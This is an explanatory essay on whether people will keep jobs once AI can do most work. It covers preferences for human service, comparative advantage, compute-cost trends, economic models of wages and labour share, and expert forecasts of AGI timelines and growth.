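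Customers may want someone to hold responsible, because even an excellent AI is sometimes wrong. Whether this keeps people employed depends largely on the law. Hospitals have to keep some doctors if the law requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis. But if hospitals are legally liable for their AI's mistakes, an injured patient can sue the hospital even when no doctor was involved.

Insurance could also determine whether firms use people or AI. Suppose a serious mistake costs $1 million, human advisers make one in every 1,000 cases, and an AI makes one in every 5,000. An insurer would have to charge at least $1,000 a case to cover the people but only $200 to cover the AI, so keeping people would cost firms more. However, copies of one AI can all fail in the same week, and an insurer that couldn't rule this out might refuse to cover the AI.

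Some people want more than compensation. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) traces moral outrage at AI partly to machines making decisions that call for a conscience. People take longer over a decision when others can judge them for it, but an AI's operators could avoid guilt by blaming the program. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), people rated AI hiring decisions without human review slightly less acceptable than a robot carer for an elderly parent. A company could meet that objection by having one person review the AI's choices, which would save that person's job but not the other jobs in the personnel department.

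The wish for a person's involvement is harder to satisfy with a machine. Relational goods are valuable partly because a person provides them. In Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), economist Adam Ozimek gives the example of the player piano. Machines have played pianos since the 1890s, but hotels and restaurants still hire pianists. More than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, the most since records began in 1850, though the population has grown more than tenfold since then.

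Musicians who accompanied silent films lost their jobs to recorded soundtracks. Their union paid for a campaign against "canned music", but audiences had come for the film and accepted the recordings. So a taste for live music protects musicians' jobs mainly when audiences come for the musicians.

Ozimek also cites waiters. Restaurants have had tablets for ordering and paying since 2013, yet the Economic Innovation Group counts 1.9 million waiters in the United States. This is weaker evidence than the piano example, because waiters also carry plates, which tablets can't do.

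### Which jobs would Americans keep for people?

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate doubts about AI's performance from objections in principle to its use. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each person read official descriptions of ten occupations and said whether AI should take over the core tasks, given what it can do now. Respondents then answered again, imagining an AI that outperformed people at a much lower cost.

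A majority supported automating 30% of the occupations with AI at its current abilities, and 58% if AI were better and cheaper. Much of the resistance to AI therefore comes from doubt about how well it works.

To measure moral objections, the researchers asked people how much they agreed with seven statements, such as that they would feel betrayed to learn that AI was doing the job. They averaged the answers into a "repugnance" score from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) explain in *Morally Repugnant AI?* that an occupation counted as morally repugnant to automate only if the whole plausible range for its average was above 4. About 12% of occupations met that standard. The economist Al Roth's blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists some of the highest and lowest scores.

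| Job | Score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| File clerks | 2.17 |
| Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Hearing officers and administrative law judges | 5.62 |
| Therapists for couples and families | 5.64 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Clergy | 5.91 |

Only about 25 people rated each occupation, so small differences between scores mean little. The scale also combines different motives. People may want a human judge so that someone is accountable for the verdict, but they want human athletes because they want to see what people can do. They might therefore accept AI in some of the 12% of occupations if the law assigned responsibility another way.

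Survey respondents said what they would support, which may differ from what they would buy. If two thirds of parents rejected robot childcare and the rest bought it, many childcare workers would still lose their jobs. But a majority that large could persuade a government to ban it.

Moral views seem to affect behaviour. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes research by de Mello and colleagues in which an increase of one standard deviation in people's moral objections to AI predicted a 42% drop in their use of it, even when it would have benefited them. This is a correlation, and people who dislike AI for other reasons may also be quicker to call it immoral.

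People often object to AI doing some parts of a job but not others. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their own work. One academic would let AI suggest the key points of a lecture but not write the whole lecture. Someone in marketing would use it for infographics but not for pictures of products for sale, because buyers have to be able to trust those pictures.

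These are some of the likeliest jobs to stay with people after AI can do the work:

| Job | Why people might want a human | How AI could still reduce the number of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Clergy | A shared faith and a personal presence | One priest, with AI help, serves more people |
| Performers and athletes | Audiences come to see what a person can do | AI entertainment competes for their time |
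| Elected officials | Voters want a representative who shares their interests and whom they can remove | AI replaces advisers and office staff |
| Judges | The losing side wants a person to answer for the decision | Each judge decides more cases |
| Nannies, carers and therapists | Human attention is part of the care | Robots do the lifting, and AI offers cheap therapy online |

Elected officials' jobs are probably the safest, because the law would have to change before a machine could hold office, and the legislators who would have to change it hold some of those jobs themselves.

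Moral objections seem to give sales jobs little protection. Search marketing strategists had one of the lowest scores in the survey, and the Harvard Business School AI Institute says people would hand cashiers' work to AI before it is ready to do it. Ozimek thinks human sellers will last longest in luxury shops, where buyers of expensive cars, watches and suits expect personal attention. He says he has no data on this, and most shop workers sell cheaper things.

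### Do richer people want more human service?

In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago's business school, argues that demand for relational goods will grow as AI makes people richer. He doesn't assume AI will stay weak. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), he and Moll call themselves "extremely bullish" on AI.

Imas argues that AI will make ordinary goods cheap, so the same income will buy more. People spend the extra money in different proportions than before. As food got cheaper, for example, the share of American workers in farming fell from about 40% in 1900 to under 2% now. He expects the next shift to be towards education, care, hospitality, therapy and crafts, where customers value the person who does the work.

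The Baumol effect would push spending the same way by making human services relatively expensive, but Imas thinks rising incomes matter more. He cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

Current spending fits his account. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. But these categories also include things that don't depend on human contact, such as television subscriptions, so we can't tell from these figures how much people paid for human contact.

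Imas has also tested one reason people might pay for it. He and Kristóf Madarász offered people a product and told some of them that a randomly chosen group wouldn't be able to get it. Those people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off, and the random exclusion gave them no information about the product's quality. Imas concludes that people enjoy having what others want and can't have.

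Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid for physical art prints, varying how much AI was said to have contributed and whether there was one copy or many. People valued human-made work 44% more when it was the only copy, but AI-generated work only 21% more. Imas thinks people regard AI work as something anyone could reproduce, even when they are told that only one copy exists.

The print experiment supports a premium for human art, but it is weak evidence about most relational jobs, because exclusivity isn't why parents value a good nursery teacher. A company can also make machine-made goods exclusive by producing only a few, and the AI print did gain value from being unique. Imas's case for nurses, teachers and waiters depends on the value of their warmth and attention, which neither experiment measured.

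Other research suggests that the premium for human art is fragile. In experiments published as *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people valued art less when its label mentioned AI, even if AI had only assisted the artist. But they didn't value the same unlabelled work more highly when nothing mentioned AI, according to Columbia Business School. The preference for human art seems to depend on people being reminded of AI art. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Goldberg and Lam conclude that AI-generated creative work substitutes for human work.

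### Would the preference survive a much better machine?

Preferring a human is easy when the prices are similar. If a human tutor costs $50 an hour and a better AI tutor costs 50 cents, three hours a week costs $7,800 a year with the human and $78 with the AI. Many families that told a survey they preferred people would then choose the AI. Imas accepts that craftsmen lost customers to cheap factory goods in this way, but he argues that people will return to human-made things once they can easily afford everything else.

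Carl Shulman doubts that people will insist on a human even for childcare. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, he responded to a prediction that nobody would ever want a robot nanny. He imagined one that was funnier and more attentive than the best human nanny, had learned from millions of children, could handle medical emergencies and never lost patience once the parents left. It would also be available day and night, which would take more than four full-time human nannies.

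He also argues that exchanging human services makes little sense among people with similar incomes, because they would have to work about an hour to pay for an hour of someone else's time. Few parents would spend all day looking after another family's child to pay for worse care for their own. This objection is strong for one-to-one care but weak when one person serves many, since a singer with an audience of a thousand needs only a small payment from each. It is also weak where incomes are very unequal, because a rich family can buy many hours of someone's time with one hour of its own earnings.

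Shulman also assumes that the robot nanny is safe. Parents would need a lot of evidence of that before leaving a baby with a superintelligent robot, and a few well-publicised accidents could set back demand for years. If the robots proved safe, though, some parents would probably feel guilty about choosing a riskier human.

Another problem is that human services take up the customer's time as well as the worker's, as Philip Trammell points out in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). As machine-made entertainment improves, an evening at a mediocre play means giving up something better, so some people wouldn't go even if the ticket were free. People already spend more in total on films than on live theatre.

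Trammell also doubts that we can predict how everyone will spend in future from how the rich spend today. At any one time the rich buy more human services than the poor, but societies have become far richer without spending most of their money on performers, because inventors keep coming up with new things to buy. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the American economy, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. Imas replies that relational work is much broader than the arts. He is right, but the broader category also includes more work that customers would happily leave to a machine, such as preparing school timetables and hospital bills.

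Tastes may change too. Scientific American describes experiments that found no strong automatic preference for human over AI art, and suggests that people learn their moral resistance over time. Attitudes to AI doctors and judges also differ between cultures, according to the Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace*. Children who grow up with AI tutors may find their parents' reluctance odd, or they may value human company more because they get less of it. There isn't yet much evidence either way.

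Employers could also satisfy customers with a person who does little of the work. A salesperson could wear an earpiece and repeat what an AI suggests, and a therapist could ask the questions it provides. The customer still meets a person, so the job would still exist, but employers may need fewer people to do it. Ozimek describes tablets at the restaurant chain Olive Garden that take payment and free waiters to spend time with customers. If payments and routine orders took a quarter of a waiter's time, three waiters could do the work of four.

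Some customers would feel cheated if they learned that the person they dealt with was only presenting an AI's work. The premium for human work therefore depends on customers being able to tell who did it. Imas expects a new occupation of "provenance certifiers", who would vouch that a person did the work.

### How many jobs, and who would pay?

Imas says education, care, hospitality and similar sectors already employ nearly 50 million Americans, a little under a third of all workers. But that figure includes people whom customers never meet, such as cooks and accountants. The sectors would have to more than triple in size to employ the whole workforce, even if AI took none of their existing jobs.

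The number of jobs also depends on how many customers each worker serves at once. The United States has roughly 270 million adults. If each bought ten hours a week of one-to-one human service, that would support about 67 million full-time jobs. In groups of ten, the same hours would support fewer than 7 million. Ten hours a week of individual attention is a lot for a healthy adult, though young children and frail old people need far more.

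Customers would also need an income. If AI replaced most workers, much of the income would go to the owners of machines and land. Former office workers could teach and entertain one another, but they would still have to buy food, housing and energy from those owners. Their money would run out unless the owners bought enough services from them or governments redistributed enough income.

Imas thinks the rich would keep spending because the desire for exclusive things is hard to satisfy. But if the richest 1% of American adults had to support 50 million service jobs by themselves, each would have to employ the equivalent of about 18 full-time staff. Some would enjoy that, but Trammell expects wealth to pass increasingly to people who compete by investing, whether they invest in sports teams and rockets or just try to rank higher on the list of the richest.

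If taxes or shared ownership spread income more widely, many more people could afford human teachers, carers and musicians. Some of those workers might then choose not to work, which would make human service scarcer and more expensive. Pay for these jobs would depend on what else people could do for a living.

Imas limits his optimism to rich countries. Poorer countries that export goods could lose those sales to automated factories before their own people could afford many services from other people. A garment worker in Bangladesh could still do well as a carer for a pensioner in Ohio, but only if she could get a visa.

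## If AI is better at everything, why would anyone hire a person?

An employer may benefit from hiring a person who is worse than an AI at every task, because computing time spent on one task isn't available for another. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo applied to trade between countries. A worker or machine has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others would by doing it.

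### A worked example

Suppose a company has 40 customers to call each day and a fixed amount of computing time. An AI and a person could each make sales calls or do research.

| | AI, per hour of computing | Person, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales calls | 20 | 5 |
| Research | Worth $100 | Worth $2 |

The AI is four times as fast as a person at calls and 50 times as productive at research. It would need two hours to make all 40 calls, and in that time it could do $200 worth of research. A person would need eight hours but could do only $16 worth of research in that time. So the company gains by hiring a person to make the calls at any wage below $200 a day, or $25 an hour.

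The result depends on computing time being limited. If the company could rent more for $10 an hour, the AI could make the calls for $20, and the company would pay a person at most $2.50 an hour to make them. When a person and an AI can do the work equally well, an employer will pay the person no more than the cost of the computing needed to do the same work.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) applies this reasoning to medicine. He imagines that a one-hour appointment is worth $1,000 with an AI doctor and $200 with a human one. If the same computing power could do electrical engineering worth $2,000, the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. But this works only while there is enough $2,000 engineering work to use every chip. Once the best remaining engineering work is worth $900, the next chip produces more value treating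 patients.

### How fast could the ceiling fall?

Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that takes $20 of computing today would cost about $1.54 after one year and 12 cents after two. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

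Costs may fall more slowly than that for most paid work. Roodman and Bye found that the decline in the cost of reaching a given score slows from 75-fold a year when AI first reaches it to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold on another. Benchmark costs also leave out much of what a company pays for finished work, such as the wages of staff who check it.

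But a slower decline might protect a job for only another year or so. Suppose an AI uses $1,000 of computing to do an hour's work that a person does for $20. If computing costs for the same work fall 13-fold a year, the AI becomes cheaper after about a year and a half. If they fall fivefold a year, the low end of the range in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, it takes just under two and a half years.

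At the prices in Tannenbaum's trial, a website chat worker who now costs $20 an hour would have to work for about 35 cents an hour to match the AI's price. Catalini and colleagues expect pay for any work that is easy to measure to fall towards the cost of computing, no matter how much training the work requires or how prestigious it is.

### Could demand keep computing expensive?

The cost of AI work is the chip time it takes multiplied by the price of that time. Better software reduces the chip time needed, but strong demand can raise its price. In October 2026 the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, even though the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

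Rental prices for AI chips don't all move together. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of Nvidia's B200 chip at $9.52 an hour in late November, up from the week before, while the price of the more expensive B300 had fallen.

Chip rents would have to rise enormously to protect wages. If the chip time needed for a task fell 13-fold a year, a B200 would have to rent for about $124 an hour after one year and $1,600 after two to keep the cost of the task the same. At $124 an hour, a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars would earn more than $1 million if it ran all year, so manufacturers would have a very strong reason to make more. Chip factories take time to build, which could keep rents high for some years, but probably not permanently.

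### Noah Smith's case for lasting work

Smith accepts that AI may one day be better than people at everything, but he thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs, because a shortage of computing power limits AI but not people. Some readers objected that computing would become extremely cheap. He replied that this wouldn't matter, however abundant computing became, because more AI makes society richer, and a richer society finds more valuable things for AI to do. If income per person reached $10 million a year, he suggests, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

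Customers who can afford a $300 haircut would pay that much only if a machine couldn't cut hair as well for less, or if they wanted a human hairdresser. Trammell and Korinek show that if a machine can do a job at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make the machine profitable to build. Smith's argument therefore holds only if AI stays expensive for the particular job, however rich society becomes.

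Smith also gives the example of a venture capitalist who hires a secretary even though he types faster than the secretary does, because his time is worth more when he spends it making deals. The hire makes sense because there is only one of him. If he could copy himself for less than a secretary's pay, he would have a copy do the typing. Developers can copy AI wherever there are chips to run it, and manufacturers can build more chips and robots.

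Smith answers that expanding computing capacity is hard because the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But newer factories also make much more powerful chips, so computing has still become far cheaper.

When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not certain. He also recommended laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. Such limits would make his argument much stronger, because they would keep AI scarce no matter how quickly companies could otherwise expand it.

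### When the wage is too low

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that anyone can live on their wages. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that the principle implies nothing about how many jobs there will be or what they will pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that the wage at which employers would hire everyone might be below subsistence.

Machines replaced most horses even though horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Smith explains that people had more profitable uses for the urban land and human care that horses needed. He thinks people and AI would compete mainly for energy, and that AI's owners could make fuel and even food unaffordable. He expects most governments to intervene before that happens.

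Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it, according to Trammell and Korinek. But people need to build solar panels to turn that sunlight into electricity, so AI could still make energy expensive for years.

Workers would compete with AI for investment too. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which investors can buy equipment for people or build robots that work without them. When robots improve, investors move money into them until both investments earn the same return. This leaves each worker with less equipment, so wages can fall even while total output rises. If equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that uses human workers, making robots four times as efficient halves wages, unless people also become more productive.

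Employing people also has overheads, such as recruitment, supervision and insurance. If these come to $5 an hour and an AI can do an hour's work for $1.54, the AI would be cheaper even if the person worked for free. AI has overheads too, but a company can spread the cost of setting up one system over thousands of copies. A minimum wage would prevent very low pay, but employers might then stop offering the jobs.

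### Restrepo's world in which nobody would miss us

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo works out what would eventually happen to wages if AGI arrived. He defines AGI as AI that can do all economically valuable work, including physical work through machines, if it has enough computing power. He assumes that the supply of computing power keeps growing.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds, essential and supplementary. Essential work, which he calls "bottleneck" work, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as hospitality, the arts and customer support.

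Restrepo explains why comparative advantage wouldn't leave any essential work entirely to people. If only people did an essential task, its output would stay roughly fixed while the rest of the economy expanded. Moving some computing power to that task would eventually raise total output more than using it elsewhere would. AI would therefore end up doing every kind of essential work, though people could work alongside it.

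This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, in which a very large country that trades with a small one may produce both goods and determine their relative price. AI corresponds to the large country in Restrepo's model.

A person is then worth the computing that their work saves. In the sales example, an hour of a person's calls saves 15 minutes of computing. If an hour of computing is worth $100, the person's hour is worth $25. When all work is essential, total output is

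output = *A* × (computing + computing saved by people)

where *A* is the value of one more unit of computing. As computing grows, the amount saved by people stays the same, so their share of income tends to zero. People might keep some supplementary work to themselves, but it wouldn't pay more than the computing needed to replace them.

Restrepo's model contradicts Smith's claim that the value of AI's time keeps rising as AI becomes more abundant. When a shortage of computing limits automation, each unit of computing loses value as the supply grows, until its value settles at a constant level. Wages could keep rising if technology made each unit of computing more productive, as it does in an extended version of the model where AI also does scientific research. Even then, labour's share of income would tend to zero. Restrepo also assumes that the amount of computing needed for each task eventually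 stops falling. While that amount is still falling, the ceiling on wages could keep falling too.

Total wages wouldn't have to fall below their earlier level. Restrepo imagines a representative group of workers leaving to carry on the old economy without AI. They would produce as much as before, so in a competitive economy their combined pay for staying can't be lower. But this applies only to the total, and many individuals could end up much worse off.

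The argument also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. A group that left would need land, energy and materials, and AI's owners might outbid it. Economist Seth Benzell raised this objection on a podcast about the paper (Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*). He still thought there was a 70% chance that average pay would be higher a century after AGI than today.

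Benzell gave a more than 90% chance that the labour share would fall very far, from about 60% now to perhaps 5%, 10% or 20%. But he gave less than a 10% chance that it would fall below 1% within that century. One of his reasons was that some payments can go only to people. In a Jewish ceremony for a firstborn son, for example, the parents pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. His co-host, Andrey Fradkin, replied that it was easy to imagine a virtual priest.

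Restrepo's model gives no date for any of this, but his figures suggest it could take a while. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ calculations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all the world's computers. If AI needed as much computing as a brain for the same work, and computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate Epoch AI found, computers would take almost 12 years to catch up. People could still earn up to half of all income at that point. But AI can already do some jobs with very little computing, and people in those jobs would have much less time.

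How wages changed would also depend on what was holding automation back. If chips were scarce, companies would automate gradually and total wages would rise as they did. If chips were plentiful but the software was missing, each breakthrough could let AI take over a kind of work at once. Pay in an occupation would drop suddenly when AI learned the last task in it that only people could do. A superintelligence that arrived before there were enough chips to run it everywhere would probably replace people gradually in work that needs a lot of computing, but it could take over website chat almost immediately.

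### When wages rise and when they collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) describe a race between automation and investment. They rank tasks by complexity, for example by how much computing each needs, and assume machines can do every task below a limit that rises over time. Automation makes the economy more productive, which can raise wages, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. Investment in more machines raises wages by making the tasks that still need people more valuable.

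In the basic model, a machine can do as much of an automated task as a worker can. Workers remain scarce, and well paid, only if there are more machines for each automated task than workers for each remaining task. The number of machines needed rises steeply as automation nears completion:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Machines needed for each worker |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 1 |
| 90% | More than 9 |
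| 99% | More than 99 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

The number of machines therefore has to rise elevenfold as automation goes from 90% to 99%. That requires growth of about 13% a year if it takes 20 years, or about 62% a year if it takes five. Without enough investment, wages fall to the cost of renting a machine for the same work, even though some tasks still need people. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) similarly warns that wages may fall even if AI never automates everything.

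Wages can rise forever if some tasks always remain too complex for machines and the share of tasks left to people shrinks slowly enough. But if there is a limit to how complex human work gets, machines eventually do all of it, and wages collapse no matter how much people save and invest.

Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 20 years and within five. The economy grew about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario, but wages collapsed as full automation approached. In another simulation, AI automated a large share of work quickly and left a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapsed at first, then recovered once investment caught up. That recovery might come too late for someone who had already lost a home or retired.

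When wages collapse in the model, they stay above zero because people can still do useful work after full automation, but they no longer earn extra for being irreplaceable. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge. Slowing automation could also help workers considerably, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output.

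### Could AI produce nearly everything while people still had jobs?

AI could dominate production while many people still have jobs. Suppose workers now receive 60% of all income. If the economy grew twentyfold and their share fell to 6%, their total pay would double, but the other 94% would go to the owners of computing and other assets. If the economy grew only fivefold, the same fall in their share would halve their total pay.

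Restrepo observes that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but that the same loss would barely affect an economy run by AGI. People could still want the work for the income. Someone who owned shares in AI companies might turn down a job at $3 an hour, while someone with no other income might have to take it.

Comparative advantage does little to protect sales chat staff, because an AI can do their work for a few cents. Account managers might keep their jobs longer if replacing them took weeks of computing for each customer, but only until that computing cost less than employing them.

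## When do forecasters expect it, and why do they disagree?

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined forecast, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, the date was 2116, even though this looks like the same event.

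### Why the two dates are 69 years apart

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to take over every occupation. Both questions told respondents to ignore adoption and any advantage of simply being human. The gap between the answers also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't a quirk of one sample.

The researchers who ran the survey don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the people asked about full automation gave a date, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking of a hard case may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have been thinking of physical work or adoption,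 despite the instructions.

The format of the question affected the forecasts. Some respondents gave the year in which they thought the chance of machines beating people at every task would reach 50%, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave the chance for each of a set of fixed years, and their answers implied that it would reach 50% in 34 years. Because a change of format can double the estimate, neither 2047 nor 2116 is a very reliable date.

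Researchers expected machines to be able to sell long before they could do every job. In the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median forecast was 2031 for retail work and 122 years away for full automation of labour. In 2023, sales wasn't among the five fields that respondents named most often as the last to be automated. They named computer and mathematical work most often, but AI has since changed software engineering more than any other occupation.

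The 2023 respondents also thought AI was 27 years from solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but the Navier–Stokes proof came less than three years later. AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In April and May 2026, it asked them about a narrower milestone. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

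- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The panel estimated when more than half of its members would agree that such a system exists. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance of this happening this century. Assuming it does, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Combining the experts' answers gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

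An AI that only just met this definition would be too expensive to replace most employees, but if prices kept falling at recent rates, it would be cheap enough within about a year.

The panel's forecasts for some tests have been too cautious. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, the research group METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In an earlier survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards, though the problems change over time and later ones may be harder.

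Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. Its respondents expected AI to advance quickly, and half of them thought it would match people at everything by 2030. Their accuracy is some reason to move the panel's dates earlier. But the forecasts that can be checked so far are about test scores, and nobody yet has a record of predicting when AI will take over occupations.

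Individual forecasters also change their minds often. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, shifted to later dates for AGI during 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026.

The widest gap is between people who build AI and everyone else. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reports that 91% of the company's staff who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Another 40% of the adults said AI would never make such a discovery. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Anthropic's staff see new models before anyone else, which is a good reason to take their view seriously, but their company benefits when people expect a lot from AI.

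### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen to jobs and growth by 2030 under three sets of assumptions. They don't predict a date or say how likely each set is. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, published the study in September.

In their model, the amount of work AI does depends on the share of tasks it can do and how often people use it for them. AI does some of this work alone, which displaces workers, and the rest alongside a person. Displaced office workers then look for jobs elsewhere, and many take a long time to find one.

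| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| Economic growth a year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
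| Change in cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Cognitive occupations employ about 62% of American workers, so in the extreme scenario AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could do 14% of all tasks and that people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work. That share would have to almost triple in three and a half years to reach the modest scenario, and grow more than twentyfold to reach the extreme one.

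Even in the extreme scenario, nearly four in five cognitive jobs would still exist, but unemployment across the whole economy would reach 11.9%, higher than after the 2008 financial crisis.

The unemployment figures depend heavily on how fast wages adjust, and economists have no agreed estimate of that. In the extreme scenario, if wages could fall freely, only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but pay for cognitive work would be 42% lower than without AI. If wages hardly moved, 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

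Workers in other occupations would earn 34% more than without AI, largely because the model includes no rapid progress in robotics. Their gains would almost exactly offset the losses of cognitive workers, so the whole increase in national income would go to owners of capital. The model also leaves out the further job losses that could follow if unemployed people spent less.

Korinek and colleagues count all sales jobs as cognitive, including cashiers and shop assistants. Much of that work is physical, so their model probably overestimates how quickly AI could replace sales workers as a group. Sales workers may also find it easier than some others to move out of cognitive work. Among unemployed sales and office workers who find a job, 28% take one outside the cognitive occupations, compared with 10% of managers and professionals.

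The researchers also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected and ran the answers through the model. The typical result was close to the substantial scenario, with cognitive employment falling by 4.2%. But opinions varied widely, with about 30% of people expecting AI to save no time on a task that suited it and 49% expecting it to at least halve the time.

### Will the economy grow by 5% or 15% a year?

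Forecasts of economic growth differ even more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas quote Amodei's view that AI could raise growth to between 10% and 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that annual growth could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for the economy to double in a single year during the 2030s. Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable expectation.

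They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. For example, an economy that doubles in 15 years grows by about 4.7% a year.

| Growth every year | Who mentions it | Size of the economy after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Recent trend | 1.3 times today's |
| 4.7% | Moll and Imas | 2 times |
| 10% | Amodei, lower figure | 4 times |
| 15% | Amodei, upper figure | 8 times |
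| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 51 times |
| 100% | Douglas | 33,000 times |

This is a useful check on casual claims of 30% growth, but a weaker argument against a few years of very fast growth. If the economy grew by 2% a year for ten years and then by 15% a year for five, it would be about 2.5 times its present size, an average of only 6% a year. Someone could find that total plausible and still expect double-digit growth in the late 2030s.

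Moll and Imas accept that standard economic theory allows explosive growth. Normally, adding more machines brings smaller and smaller gains because there aren't enough workers to use them, but machines that replace workers remove that limit. They argue that rapid growth would require five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
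3. Someone can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy too much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

The second assumption is the hardest to defend, since people have tended to spend a smaller share of their income on whatever became cheap. The fourth seems less of an obstacle, because cyberattacks would have to cut output by a further 4% or so every year to bring growth down from 15% to 10%.

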